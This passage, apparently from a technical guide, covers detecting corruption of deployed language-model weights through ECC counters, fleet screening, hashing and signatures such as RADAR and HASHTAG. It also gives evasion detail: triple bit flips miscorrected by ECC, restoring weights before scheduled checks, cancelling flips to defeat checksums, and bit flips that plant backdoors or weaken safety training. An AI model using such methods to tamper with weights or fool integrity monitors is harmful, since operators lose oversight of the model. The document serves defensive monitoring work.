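Random flips can produce coherent errors too. Wen and colleagues sorted damaged answers into malformed tokens, drift into another language, readable text with faulty logic, and answers that stop too early. Faulty logic was the most common type at low error rates, and malformed tokens became the most common as the rate rose. The flips probably didn't cause all of the faulty logic, because undamaged models also make mistakes on hard maths problems, and at the lowest rate tested, a 16-bit model with 8 billion parameters would have had a flipped bit in only about one trial in eight.

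Accuracy can also understate the damage. In one list of 64 flips that Wang and colleagues tested on Llama-2-7B, at least 14 lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by less than a tenth, yet made it give the same answer to more than half of them, usually "A". On another list, 61 of the 64 flips raised perplexity from about 8 to over 1,000, but only one halved the accuracy score. Guessing scores 25% on these questions and the clean model scored 47.1%, so even a model reduced to guessing would keep more than half its score. Most of these flips also made the model's preferred reply something other than A, B, C or D at least 90% of the time. A test that compares only those four letters would miss this.

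### Four outcomes and the checks that can see them

Sorting changes by what someone outside the model could observe is useful for monitoring. The table assumes that the fault is in the stored weights, not in the chip's arithmetic.

| Outcome | Checks that can see it | Checks that will probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | Comparing the weights with a trusted record | Any check of the answers |
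| Crash or gibberish | Process monitoring, tests for invalid numbers, simple tests for repetition or malformed text | Averages over a large service, if only one replica is affected |
| Fluent but less accurate | Comparing the weights, questions with known answers, perplexity on a fixed text, exact comparison of computed values | Tests of fluency, averages over a large service |
| Changed only on certain inputs | Comparing the weights | Any test whose inputs do not trigger the change |

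Hardware error signals are hard to place in the table because they depend on how the bit changed, not on how the change affected the model. The error log may therefore include a harmless flip but omit a very damaging one.

Faults in computation seem more likely than wrong weights to cause crashes. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) examined faults in individual GPU instructions and found that 18% to 30% ended in a failure that the system detected. A program mostly does arithmetic with a weight, so a wrong weight is more likely to produce a bad number than to stop the program.

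An operator can catch a fluent but less accurate model by regularly sending a live replica canary prompts, which have known expected answers or scores. Smaller losses in accuracy take more prompts to detect. If a model normally gets 80% of its canary prompts right, an operator would need about 2,500 independent prompts to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall of two percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Test vectors are fixed inputs for which the operator has recorded the correct internal or final values on a clean model. They can reveal the same change with far fewer inputs, because the operator compares numbers instead of counting right answers.

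A change that appears only on certain inputs can be accidental, such as a wrong weight in an expert that few requests reach, or deliberate. Liu and Chen cite work in which a single flipped bit gave a neural network a backdoor, so that it misbehaved only when an input contained a particular trigger. They also cite work in which flipped bits changed which tools an AI agent called. Xu and colleagues review evidence that a few changed bits can weaken a model's safety training while leaving its ordinary performance largely intact. A general quality test could miss any of these changes.

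Comparing the weights is therefore the only check in the table that works for every kind of damage to stored weights. The other checks are still needed because this comparison can't show whether a change matters or detect faulty arithmetic.

### Turning the outcomes into a written requirement

An operator needs a written requirement to judge whether a monitor is good enough, and that requirement must specify five things.

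The requirements for a monitor should list the causes of corruption it must cover and the data they could affect. Listing only "the weights" is too vague, because quantized models also depend on scales, and most models have normalization weights, which keep intermediate values within a suitable range. Liu and Chen's defence protects only the 8-bit weights in the main layers, and they acknowledge that embeddings, scales and normalization weights are separate targets. A monitor that covers only the main layers would miss corruption in these other values.

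The smallest change that matters can be set at a single bit or at a stated loss of quality. This choice determines how to read a check's coverage, the share of a stated class of corruptions that it detects. A check that catches every flip in the top exponent bit of a bf16 weight and nothing else covers only 1 in 16 random single-bit flips, or about 6%, but it may prevent most of the harm. Conversely, a check with 99% coverage may give little protection against an attacker, who can look for changes among the 1% it misses.

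The permitted detection delay is the longest acceptable time, or number of answers, between a corruption and the alarm. If a check runs every T minutes, takes C minutes and always detects the change, the delay is at most T + C. A replica that answers one request a second can give 3,600 bad answers during a one-hour delay. Running a check more often may not catch the changes it misses, since the same test vector will usually miss the same flip each time.

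A false-alarm budget sets how often the operator will tolerate an alarm on a healthy replica. If N replicas are each checked k times a month, and each check has probability p of raising a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms a month is N × k × p, so even a very small p can create a lot of work for staff in a large service.

Finally, the requirement should state what an adversary may control and what they may know. Liu and Chen describe three levels of knowledge: random corruption, an attacker who knows the deployed weights, and an attacker who also knows the full defence. All three could change the same part of memory. An attacker who can change the monitor's own records poses a different problem, even if they know little about the model.

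### Two worked requirements

The first example is a company that runs 128 replicas on its own cluster of 1,024 GPUs and worries only about faults. The second is a service with 16 replicas on rented machines shared with other customers. The figures are illustrative.

| | Random faults in a private cluster | Tampering on shared hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Causes covered | Single flips, bursts of up to 32 bits, defective memory rows, loading errors, stray writes, faulty arithmetic | Any deliberate change to stored weights, scales, normalization weights or embeddings |
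| Smallest change that matters | Any lasting change to stored weights; for faulty arithmetic, a two-point loss on a fixed set of questions | One bit |
| Permitted detection delay | One hour for stored weights, one day for arithmetic | A 99% chance of detecting any change that lasts ten minutes |
| False-alarm budget | One a month from the hourly checks | One a year |
| What the adversary controls | Nothing | Other customers' programs and the host's software, but not the accelerator's hardware or firmware, or the separate machine that holds the trusted record |

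The 32-bit limit for the private cluster comes from a fault in recent high-bandwidth memory that Ko and colleagues describe. One defective circuit can corrupt 32 bits in a single access, more than the memory's built-in correction can repair.

The rate of silent faults is unknown, so the company can use only reported errors as a rough guide to the delay. If its GPUs failed as often as those in Meta's training run, it would have one uncorrectable memory error about every 12 days. Hourly checks are frequent by comparison, but they add up to about 92,000 a month, so the budget allows each check only about a 1 in 92,000 chance of a false alarm. Comparing exact hashes can easily meet this limit, but a test based on answer quality would need a very cautious threshold.

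The company can keep its trusted record on the same host if no single fault can damage both the record and the weights. The shared service must keep its record elsewhere, because whoever controls the host could change the record along with the weights.

A tamperer could also learn the timetable of the checks and restore the correct weights just before each one. The shared service should therefore check at random times. If checks occur independently at an average interval of T minutes, the chance that at least one falls within a period of d minutes is

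1 − e^(−d/T).

For a 99% chance of detecting a change that lasts ten minutes, T is about 2.2 minutes. Sixteen replicas would then need about 3.9 million checks a year in total. If only one false alarm a year is acceptable, only an exact comparison is likely to be practical.

The service should assume that the attacker knows the model well, especially if the model was built from a public one. Wang and colleagues found that many bit flips that damaged a public language model also damaged image-and-text models built from it when made at the same positions in the weights, even though those models had been trained further.

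It is less certain that another customer could carry out such an attack. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could choose exactly which bits to flip on a device without error correction, and accuracy dropped sharply only after about 20 flips. GPUHammer's eight flips would be too few, though on some models one well-placed flip would be enough. An attacker who controls the host does not have these limits. An operator who trusts the host and keeps error correction on could reasonably accept a delay longer than ten minutes.

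## Reading the hardware's own error signals

Error-correcting memory checks the weights every time the accelerator reads them from memory, far more often than any software monitor could. The hardware also counts the errors it finds, and an operator can read those counts with almost no overhead while the replica keeps serving requests. But the counts do not include errors from several causes of corruption, and the hardware occasionally logs a successful repair when it has made the data worse.

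### How the code treats one, two and three flipped bits

NVIDIA's workstation and server GPUs use a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SECDED) code. When the GPU writes data, the hardware computes a few check bits from it and stores them too. When the GPU reads the data back, the hardware tests whether the data and the check bits still match.

A small code of this type protects four data bits with four check bits. Number the positions 1 to 8, and put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The hardware sets the other four bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

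- group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- all eight positions together

The hardware then stores the data 1011 as 01100110. When it reads them back, it counts the 1s in each group again. It adds 1 if group A's count is now odd, 2 if group B's is, and 4 if group C's is. If a single bit in positions 1 to 7 has flipped, the total is that bit's position.

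| Positions that flip | Odd groups | Total | Count over all eight | What the hardware does | Data the program gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, C | 5 | Odd | Flips position 5 back and logs a corrected error | 1011 (right) |
| 3 and 5 | B, C | 6 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | Nothing it can safely use |
| 1, 3 and 5 | A, B, C | 7 | Odd | Flips position 7 and logs a corrected error | 0110 (wrong) |

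With two flips and a total of 6, the overall count is even. A single flip at position 6 would have given the same total but made the count odd, so at least two bits must have flipped. The hardware can only report the error, because several different pairs would give the same total.

Three flips produce the same pattern as one flip in position 7. The hardware therefore changes a correct bit, which leaves four wrong bits and makes every group even again. The program receives the wrong data, and the log shows a repair. In longer codes, some triple flips give a total that matches no position, so the hardware can report them.

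NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from errors they caused on an A6000 that each byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data, or eight bf16 weights. But eight check bits can guarantee to correct every single flip and detect every double flip in at most 120 data bits, and 16 bytes contain 128. So either the real layout is different or some double flips also escape detection. In both cases, the hardware can repair thousands of scattered flips, but it can fail when three fall in the same small group.

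### What researchers have shown on GPU memory

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used their GPUHammer attack on an A6000 with error correction off, and flipping one bit in a classifier's weights reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Turning error correction on stopped the attack, although it can slow inference on that card by up to 10%. NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on across several generations of GPU. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Blackwell and Hopper cards that have error correction built into the memory chips use it automatically.

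GPUThor, a much stronger attack from the same university, showed that this advice was not enough. With error correction off, it flipped 57,247 bits in four banks of an A6000's memory (a bank is a section with its own rows), compared with 22 for GPUHammer. With error correction on, it caused 94 uncorrectable errors across four banks, about one an hour, and one silent corruption. In the silent corruption, three bits flipped within one protected group, then the hardware flipped a fourth bit and logged a corrected error, as in the small example.

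In August, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gave lower figures, 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, from one day of testing on one memory bank. The paper's totals cover more memory and are a better guide. In both sets of figures, the silent error came among many detected ones, so an operator watching the counters would have had plenty of warning.

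One silent error is too few to establish a ratio of silent to uncorrectable errors. If the errors were independent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from one silent error per 17 uncorrectable errors to one per several thousand. In the tests without error correction, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte groups across four cards. That is about one triple for every 190 doubles, which falls within that range.

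When error correction miscorrects a triple bit flip, the hardware adds it to the count of corrected errors, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) is wrong to state that it leaves no trace. But the operator can't distinguish it from a real repair, and NVIDIA's GPUs don't log which bits they corrected, so the operator has no address to check for a damaged weight. A rise in corrected errors is therefore a good reason to compare all the stored weights with a trusted record.

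The counters give much less warning of a patient attacker. The paper shows that someone with several days to prepare can avoid the uncorrectable errors that a cruder attack causes. A clean error log is therefore weak evidence that no attack occurred if an attacker has been able to run programs on the card for a long time.

Even a reported error can affect an answer. On the A6000, programs could keep reading the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds after the hardware detected the error. The failed repair often changed more bits, leaving between 2 and 13 wrong. An operator should discard any answer the replica was generating at the time. On this card, an uncorrectable error then stops every program until someone resets the GPU. The A100 and later server cards can often confine the failure to the program that encountered the error.

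GPUThor flipped bits on four cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. It flipped none on the A10, the A30 (which uses HBM), the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090 or newer workstation cards from the Ada generation. The researchers searched only 1 GB of memory on each card where they found no flips, so they could have missed vulnerable memory elsewhere. They turned on error correction only for the A6000, because they had rented the other three vulnerable cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable it. Anyone who rents GPUs should therefore check that error correction is on before relying on its counters.

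Lin and colleagues argue that triple flips would also get past the A100's error correction, which uses the same class of code. This follows from how the code works, but they report no flips on an A100.

### Which counters to collect, and how often

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, summarised the security notice that NVIDIA issued after GPUThor. NVIDIA recommends monitoring four signals.

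| Signal | When to raise an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | The rate rises well above that card's own history | Includes miscorrections; the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand |
| Uncorrectable errors | Every time | Misses silent corruption |
| Remapped rows | Any new, pending or failed remap | Silent corruption does not trigger a remap |
| Unexpected resets | Every time | A reset also clears some of the error counts |

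The hardware remaps a memory row with failing cells by replacing it with a spare. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* explains that the replacement is permanent but takes effect only after a GPU reset. Until then, the remap is pending, and the replica may still be using the bad row unless the card can take that part of memory out of use. Lin and colleagues found that only uncorrectable errors triggered remaps, although NVIDIA's description also allows for remaps after corrected errors.

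Meta publishes tools that read most of these counters. Its *check-nvidia-smi* includes checks for corrected errors, uncorrected errors and remaps, and its *row_remap* treats any pending or failed remap as critical. This is much stricter than NVIDIA's standard for replacing a card. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, the remap-failure flag appears only when a bank with eight remapped rows needs another, when a remapped row fails again, or after 512 remaps in total. These limits help decide whether a card is worn out, but an operator who waited for them could serve answers from failing memory for a long time. Even under GPUThor's constant attack, the A6000 took up to 18 hours to reach the first limit.

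Sampling every 30 seconds is frequent enough for most services. NVIDIA's *Health Monitoring* gives an example that uses this interval and keeps samples for ten minutes. With those settings, an operator who ran the health check every 15 minutes could miss an event in the first five minutes after the previous check. Some counts also return to zero after a reset, so the monitor should copy each reading to separate storage.

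NVIDIA's software reports "Healthy" when no enabled rule has found a problem in the saved samples. Its published rules cover uncorrectable errors, failed remaps and GPUs that need a reset, but not corrected errors. However, NVIDIA's *GPU Health Monitor*, a cluster-wide program that relies on the same health checks, lists single-bit errors among the things it monitors. An operator who needs an alarm for corrected errors should test whether the installed version raises one, or read the counter directly.

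A broken monitor can also give the same reading as a healthy card. Meta's remap check returns the same "OK" code when it is switched off as when it finds no problem. NVIDIA's cluster program can report that the monitoring service on a machine has stopped responding, though by default it takes no action. The safest rule is to treat missing readings as a fault.

### Setting a threshold for each card

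An alarm for every uncorrectable error is practical because the example cluster of 1,024 GPUs would have an estimated one every 12 days. Corrected errors are harder to judge because a healthy card may log a few, and NVIDIA's guide to managing GPU memory errors excludes corrected errors in HBM. The operator has to choose a threshold, preferably from each card's history, since some cards are much more prone to errors than others. In Lin and colleagues' tests without error correction, the A5000 had about five times as many bit flips as the A4000 in the same number of banks.

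Suppose a card normally logs one corrected error every ten days. If errors arrive independently, the number in a day follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ = 0.1. The chance of at least k errors in a day is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!).

If all 1,024 cards behaved this way, the operator could expect the following false alarms.

| Errors in a day that trigger the alarm | Chance per card per day | False alarms per month |
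|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47% | 144 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.00038% | 0.12 |

A threshold of four would give one false alarm about every eight months. However, real errors tend to cluster, because the hardware may count the same weak cell again each time the accelerator reads it. Alarms would then be more frequent than the formula predicts, so the operator should adjust the threshold after a few months of readings. Frequent alarms are also easier to tolerate if the operator responds by comparing the weights with a trusted record, which is much less disruptive than taking the card out of service.

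GPUThor would cross this threshold almost at once. On the A6000 with error correction off, it flipped about 600 bits an hour, nearly all of them the only flip in their group. If the hardware had corrected and counted each one, the count would have passed four within a minute. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors, which would take only hours at that rate. Errors can therefore continue after the count levels off, so the monitor needs an alarm on the total as well as on the rate.

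Thresholds may not carry over to newer cards. GPUs with HBM3 or GDDR7 can correct some errors inside the memory chip itself, which makes those errors less visible to the operator. A lower error count on such a card doesn't necessarily mean its memory is more reliable.

### What error correction cannot detect

The hardware computes the check bits from whatever data it is about to store, so it cannot test whether the data were correct. Suppose a faulty circuit produces 0110 when the correct result is 1011. In the small code above, the hardware stores 0110 as 11001100, which passes every check for as long as it stays in memory.

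The same thing happens when a faulty loader puts a weight in the wrong place, when other software overwrites a weight by mistake, or when an attacker who controls the host changes weights with ordinary write instructions. Unlike most forms of tampering, Rowhammer changes memory cells without a write, so the old check bits remain and often no longer match the data.

An attacker on the host could also falsify the readings that the monitor collects. NVIDIA makes the remap-failure flag available through the server's separate management hardware as well as through the host, so the monitor can read it without relying on the host's software. However, the flag can't reveal that someone has overwritten a weight with an ordinary memory write.

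Of the causes in the private cluster's requirement, error counters should reveal nearly all single flips and most defective rows. They will reveal many bursts, but some bursts will look like single flips and be miscorrected. The counters can't detect loading errors, stray writes or faulty arithmetic.

### Screening a fleet for defective chips

Meta estimates that about one device in a thousand has a fault that produces silent errors, compared with about one in a million for random bit flips from sources such as cosmic rays. It does not give separate figures for GPUs and ordinary processors, or say over what period it counted. If the estimate applies to GPUs, a cluster of 1,024 should have about one that sometimes computes wrong answers.

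A single test before deployment can't rule out such a fault, because it may appear only with age, with particular data or under certain operating conditions. Nobody can test every combination, so Meta screens its machines repeatedly, in three ways.

| Method | How it works | Time to cover the fleet | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner | Runs dedicated tests while a machine is out of service for maintenance | 45 to 60 days | Machine time during maintenance, and a long wait between tests |
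| Ripple | Runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work | Days | A small share of the computing power that users need |
| Hardware Sentinel | Looks for suspicious patterns in the exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) on each processor core | No test cycle | No test time, but engineers must collect and analyse the records |

Fleetscanner can run longer tests, but if a fault appears at a random moment, the next test is about a month away on average. Ripple is faster but less thorough. When Meta described an early version of this approach, Data Center Knowledge reported that tests during normal work would find 70% of silent corruptions within 15 days, and that only the longer tests would find the rest. At the time, Meta ran the longer tests about every six months, so the average wait is now about a third as long.

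Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41% across different chips, applications and data centres. Some advantage is plausible, because real programs use a chip in more ways than any set of tests can. But Meta does not say whether the 41% refers to the number of defective machines found, the speed of finding them or something else.

The method also depends on exceptions, and a GPU that returns a slightly wrong sum usually doesn't raise one. Hardware Sentinel may therefore be better at finding defective host processors than GPUs that silently return wrong results. Meta uses all three methods on its AI machines but reports no separate results for GPUs.

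Smaller operators can use NVIDIA's diagnostics. NVIDIA recommends running a short set of tests before a job, a medium set after a job fails, and longer sets when an administrator has isolated the machine. It also warns that these tests do not replace full offline validation. An inference replica may run for weeks without a natural break, so its operator has to take it out of service to test it.

If each test took an hour and the private cluster tested one of its 128 replicas at a time, it would lose less than 1% of its capacity, but testing all of them would take more than five days. To meet its one-day limit for faulty arithmetic, the cluster would have to keep six replicas out of service at all times, or nearly 5% of its capacity, and the test could still miss an intermittent fault.

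## Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted record

Comparing the weights in accelerator memory with a record of the correct ones can reveal changes that error-correcting memory misses. Comparing against a full second copy would be slow, so operators usually use a reference signature, a set of hashes or checksums that they compute from weights that have passed testing.

### Taking the reference signature

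The order of the steps matters because conversion and loading change the bytes.

1. Convert the model and load it on a test replica with the same software and type of accelerator as the live service.
2. Run the release evaluations on this loaded copy.
3. Divide the weights on each accelerator into blocks, compute a hash of each block, and store the hashes where neither a fault on a replica nor an attacker can change them.
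4. On each live replica, read the blocks from accelerator memory, hash them again, and compare the results with the stored hashes.
5. After the last block, start again with the first.

The evaluations in step 2 are the main protection against a faulty conversion. Loading the model on a second test replica and comparing the two sets of hashes guards against a chip that corrupts weights as it loads them.

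A trusted record of hashes is small. For example, an accelerator might hold 17.5 GB of weights in 10,000 blocks of 1.75 MB. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes for each block, so the hashes take 320 KB in total. Separate hashes also show which block has changed, while a single hash of all the weights would show only that something had changed.

The blocks have to cover everything listed in the requirement, not only the main matrices. Each block should belong to a named part of the model rather than to a range of memory addresses, because addresses can change between loads and a service may move experts between accelerators.

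A defective chip may compute the wrong hash from correct weights, which causes a false alarm. This kind of error is very unlikely to hide real corruption, because a miscalculated hash has practically no chance of matching the record. The false alarm is still useful because it points to a chip that makes arithmetic errors.

### Why a hash of the published file may not match

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows why a hash of the published model often can't replace the test replica for quantized models. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. GGUF is a format for compressed models that people often run on their own computers. Two repositories held no weights in this format, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about the conversion for someone else to rebuild the file bit for bit.

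The way the conversion program is compiled can change the weights it produces. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. The program searches for the best scale for each small group of weights, so a tiny rounding difference can change the scale it chooses and the numbers it stores. From the same source file, ordinary builds of the program on an Arm computer and an x86 computer produced different weights in three of the four formats tested. The difference had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity was 10.744 with combined operations and 10.750 without them.

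Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most, following the publisher's description, and only one came out identical. When they also supplied the precision of each part of the model and used a build that kept the two operations separate, seven of the eight matched on an x86 computer. They also could not reproduce one publisher's calibration statistics, which guide the rounding, from the same text. Using their own version changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of numbers.

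A mismatch can occur even when every number is the same. In two files, Arm and x86 computers stored different bytes for blocks that contained only zeros.

A check that tolerates small differences instead of requiring an exact match can miss deliberate changes. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, someone could have altered up to about 0.2% of the weights by one step each without exceeding the normal variation between legitimate conversions. In a model with 8 billion weights, that share would be 16 million weights. A targeted change to the embeddings also escaped the statistical test.

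Companies that convert their own models can avoid most of these problems. Liu and Tsai found that in 16 configurations, the same program produced identical output every time it ran on the same machine. A company can therefore convert the model once, copy the result to every machine, and take a separate reference signature for each type of accelerator on which the loader arranges the weights differently.

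### Checksums, hashes and keyed codes

The right kind of record depends on what might change the weights.

| Record | What it withstands | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | Any single change, if the sum is kept in full | Two changes that cancel each other |
| Cyclic redundancy check (CRC) | Short bursts and nearly all other accidents | An attacker who calculates which extra bits to flip |
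| Cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256 | An attacker who can change the weights but not the record | An attacker who can also replace the record |
| Keyed code | An attacker who can change both but does not know the key | Theft of the key, or an old set of weights restored with its old code |

A CRC or a fast 64-bit hash is enough for the private cluster, where faults are the only concern. A 32-bit CRC detects any single burst of up to 32 adjacent bits. That covers the largest burst in the cluster's requirement if the scan reads the affected bits in sequence. A change with no special pattern has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of leaving a 64-bit hash unchanged.

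Detecting deliberate changes requires a stronger record than a CRC, because an attacker can work out which further bits to flip to restore the original CRC. A SHA-256 hash is stronger because there is no known practical way to find different data with the same hash. However, an attacker who can overwrite the record could replace it with the hash of the altered weights, so the shared service keeps its record on a separate machine.

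A keyed code, also called a message authentication code, is calculated from the weights and a secret key. It can stay next to the weights because an attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for altered weights. The calculation should also include the model's version number, or an attacker could put back an older version with its own valid code.

In *ModelShield*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that an ordinary hash is safe from Rowhammer even when it is stored in the same memory as the weights. They write that each memory cell can flip in only one direction, and that all the cells in a row share that direction. Changing a weight changes about half the bits of its hash, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, so Rowhammer could almost never produce the new hash. This argument does not apply to the shared service, because an attacker who controls the host can write any value.

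### RADAR's two-bit signature

Early work on these checks used small image classifiers, often on modest processors, where hashing every weight for every image took a lot of computation. Several researchers therefore designed checks that needed less computation and targeted the most damaging bit flips.

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) ran the chosen-bit attack of Rakin, He and Fan 100 times on each of two classifiers with 8-bit weights, flipping ten bits each time. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 were in the top bit of a weight, as were 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. The researchers therefore concentrated their check on the top bit.

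RADAR divides the weights into groups and adds up each group. If the sum is M, the signature consists of two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.

For example, a group of four weights, 10, −5, 20 and 7, has a sum of 32, so both bits of its signature are 0. Flipping the top bit of 10 changes that weight to −118 and the sum to −96. Dividing −96 by either 256 or 128 and rounding down gives −1, which is odd, so both bits become 1 and the check detects the change.

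An attacker can hide this flip by also flipping the top bit of −5, which changes the value to 123. The first flip subtracts 128 from the sum and the second adds 128, so the sum is 32 again and the signature matches.

To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. The table shows what happens if the key reverses the sign of the second weight.

| Weights in memory | Plain sum | S_A, S_B | Sum with second sign reversed | S_A, S_B |
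|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −5, 20, 7 (correct) | 32 | 0, 0 | 42 | 0, 0 |
| −118, −5, 20, 7 | −96 | 1, 1 | −86 | 1, 1 |
| −118, 123, 20, 7 | 32 | 0, 0 | −214 | 1, 0 |
| 74, −5, 20, 7 | 96 | 0, 0 | 106 | 0, 0 |

With the sign reversed, both flips lower the sum, so it falls by 256 and S_A changes. Secret random signs therefore give a pair of opposite flips, which a plain sum would always miss, an even chance of detection. The attacker doesn't know which signs the key reverses, so they can't tell which pairs will cancel. However, two flips in the same direction, which a plain sum would catch, now cancel half the time.

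RADAR reduces the problem further by building each group from weights that are far apart in memory, and the spacing between them can also be kept secret. Li and colleagues tested this against an attacker who added ten bit flips to cancel the original ten. Detection dropped sharply when each group contained neighbouring weights, but changed little when the weights were spread out.

RADAR's main gap is that it misses many flips below the top bit. In the last row of the table, flipping the second-highest bit of 10 gives 74, which adds only 64 to the sum and leaves the signature unchanged. If sums are spread evenly, RADAR detects all flips in the top bit, half of those in the next bit, a quarter of those in the one after that, and so on down to 1 in 128 for the lowest bit. It therefore detects about 25% of random single-bit flips.

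Li and colleagues suggest a third signature bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, which would catch the change from 10 to 74. They also point out that an attacker who avoids the top bit has to flip about 30 bits instead of 10 to do similar damage to ResNet-20.

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected 9.6 of ten chosen flips on average. It also roughly repairs the damage by setting every weight in a damaged group to zero. Ten flips reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and this repair restored it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract gives a figure above 69%, which these results do not support. The repair works because most weights in these networks are already close to zero. Li and colleagues did not test it on a language model.

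In a simulation of an eight-core Arm processor, RADAR added 0.58% to the running time when each group held neighbouring weights and 1.83% when the weights in a group were spread out. A CRC added nearly 10%. The signatures for ResNet-18 took 5.6 KB, small enough to fit in protected memory on the chip. With the same group size, the signatures for a language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take about 34 MB.

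### Hashing selected layers, or all of them

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, saved time by checking only a few layers. They estimated how much a change in each weight p would affect the loss L, using

sensitivity ∝ (p × ∂L/∂p)²,

and ranked the layers by the average for their five most sensitive weights. For each chosen layer, HASHTAG computes an 8-bit hash one weight at a time:

hᵢ = T(hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ).

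Here xᵢ is the next weight, ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and T is a table of the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Each number appears in T exactly once, so different inputs always give different outputs. One altered weight therefore changes every later value of h, including the last. If two or more weights change, the later changes have a 1 in 256 chance of undoing the effect of the first.

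HASHTAG detected every attack on six image classifiers after checking one to five layers, and raised no false alarms. These results probably overstate how useful it would be to an operator. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers the system checks, but the attack they tested did not try to avoid those layers. The method would also miss any random fault in the layers it does not check.

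*Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (2020) describes an earlier check that also covers only sensitive weights. The check is designed to distinguish an attack from random flips that do little harm, so it is a poor fit for an operator who wants to detect failing memory. In the comparison by Javaheripi and Koushanfar, it detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 but raised a false alarm on 12% of undamaged copies. The false-alarm rates for two larger classifiers were 4% and 6%.

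ModelShield checks every weight by hashing the whole network after each inference, before the system returns the result. Guo and colleagues report that, without further changes, this can make inference up to seven times slower. In their worst case, a classifier called VGG-11 took 21 milliseconds to process an image, and checking the weights with SHA-256 took another 164 milliseconds.

Two changes removed nearly all of this delay. Guo and colleagues first replaced SHA-256 with xxHash, a faster function that is not designed to stop an attacker from finding two inputs with the same hash. The check then took 22 milliseconds. Next, they split each layer into chunks so that many GPU threads could work at once, and hashed the chunk hashes together at the end. If a layer has n pieces of data, c chunks and a time t for each step, the total time is

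(n/c − 1)t + (c − 1)t,

which is smallest when c = √n. The check now took 0.37 milliseconds, or 1.8% of the inference time. Most of the original delay therefore came from hashing each layer in sequence on a processor that works best in parallel.

### What it costs to scan a large language model

A model with 70 billion bf16 weights takes up 140 GB, or 17.5 GB on each of eight accelerators. If each accelerator can read 3.35 TB from memory per second, one pass over its weights takes

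17.5 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 5.2 milliseconds.

Generating text also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so an operator may want to limit the scan to 1% of it. A pass would then take about half a second and slow the replica by roughly 1%.

This is a lower bound, because it leaves out the time to compute the hashes and assumes memory always runs at its top speed. None of these studies timed a hash of a large language model, but ModelShield's results allow a rough estimate for a slower case. The largest layer in VGG-11 has about 2.36 million 8-bit weights. ModelShield hashed it in 0.37 milliseconds on a GTX 1080 Ti, an old gaming card, which is a speed of at least 6.4 GB per second. At that speed, hashing 17.5 GB would take 2.7 seconds. Newer accelerators should be faster, although SHA-256 takes more work than xxHash.

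The private cluster needs a full check every hour, and the shared service needs one every 2.2 minutes on average.

| Scanning speed | Time per pass | Share of time, hourly checks | Share of time, checks every 2.2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth alone | 5.2 ms | 0.00015% | 0.004% |
| ModelShield's speed on an old GPU | 2.7 s | 0.08% | 2.1% |

Even the slower estimate is affordable for both services.

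Xu and colleagues, who designed the attack that leaves a model fluent but wrong, by contrast call scanning billions of parameters "prohibitively expensive", but give no measurement. They had in mind edge devices such as phones, which have much slower memory. Suppose such a device reads 50 GB per second and holds an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. One pass would take 0.16 seconds at full bandwidth, or 16 seconds at 1% of it. The claim therefore looks wrong for periodic checks, especially in a data centre, although a full scan before every token would be too slow and battery life might limit how often an edge device could scan.

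### Checking a sample of the blocks

An operator can spread the cost by checking only some blocks in each pass. If m of N blocks have changed and the pass checks s blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one changed block is

1 − C(N − m, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When only one block has changed, this equals s/N. With one altered block among 10,000 and 100 blocks in each pass, the chance is 1% per pass.

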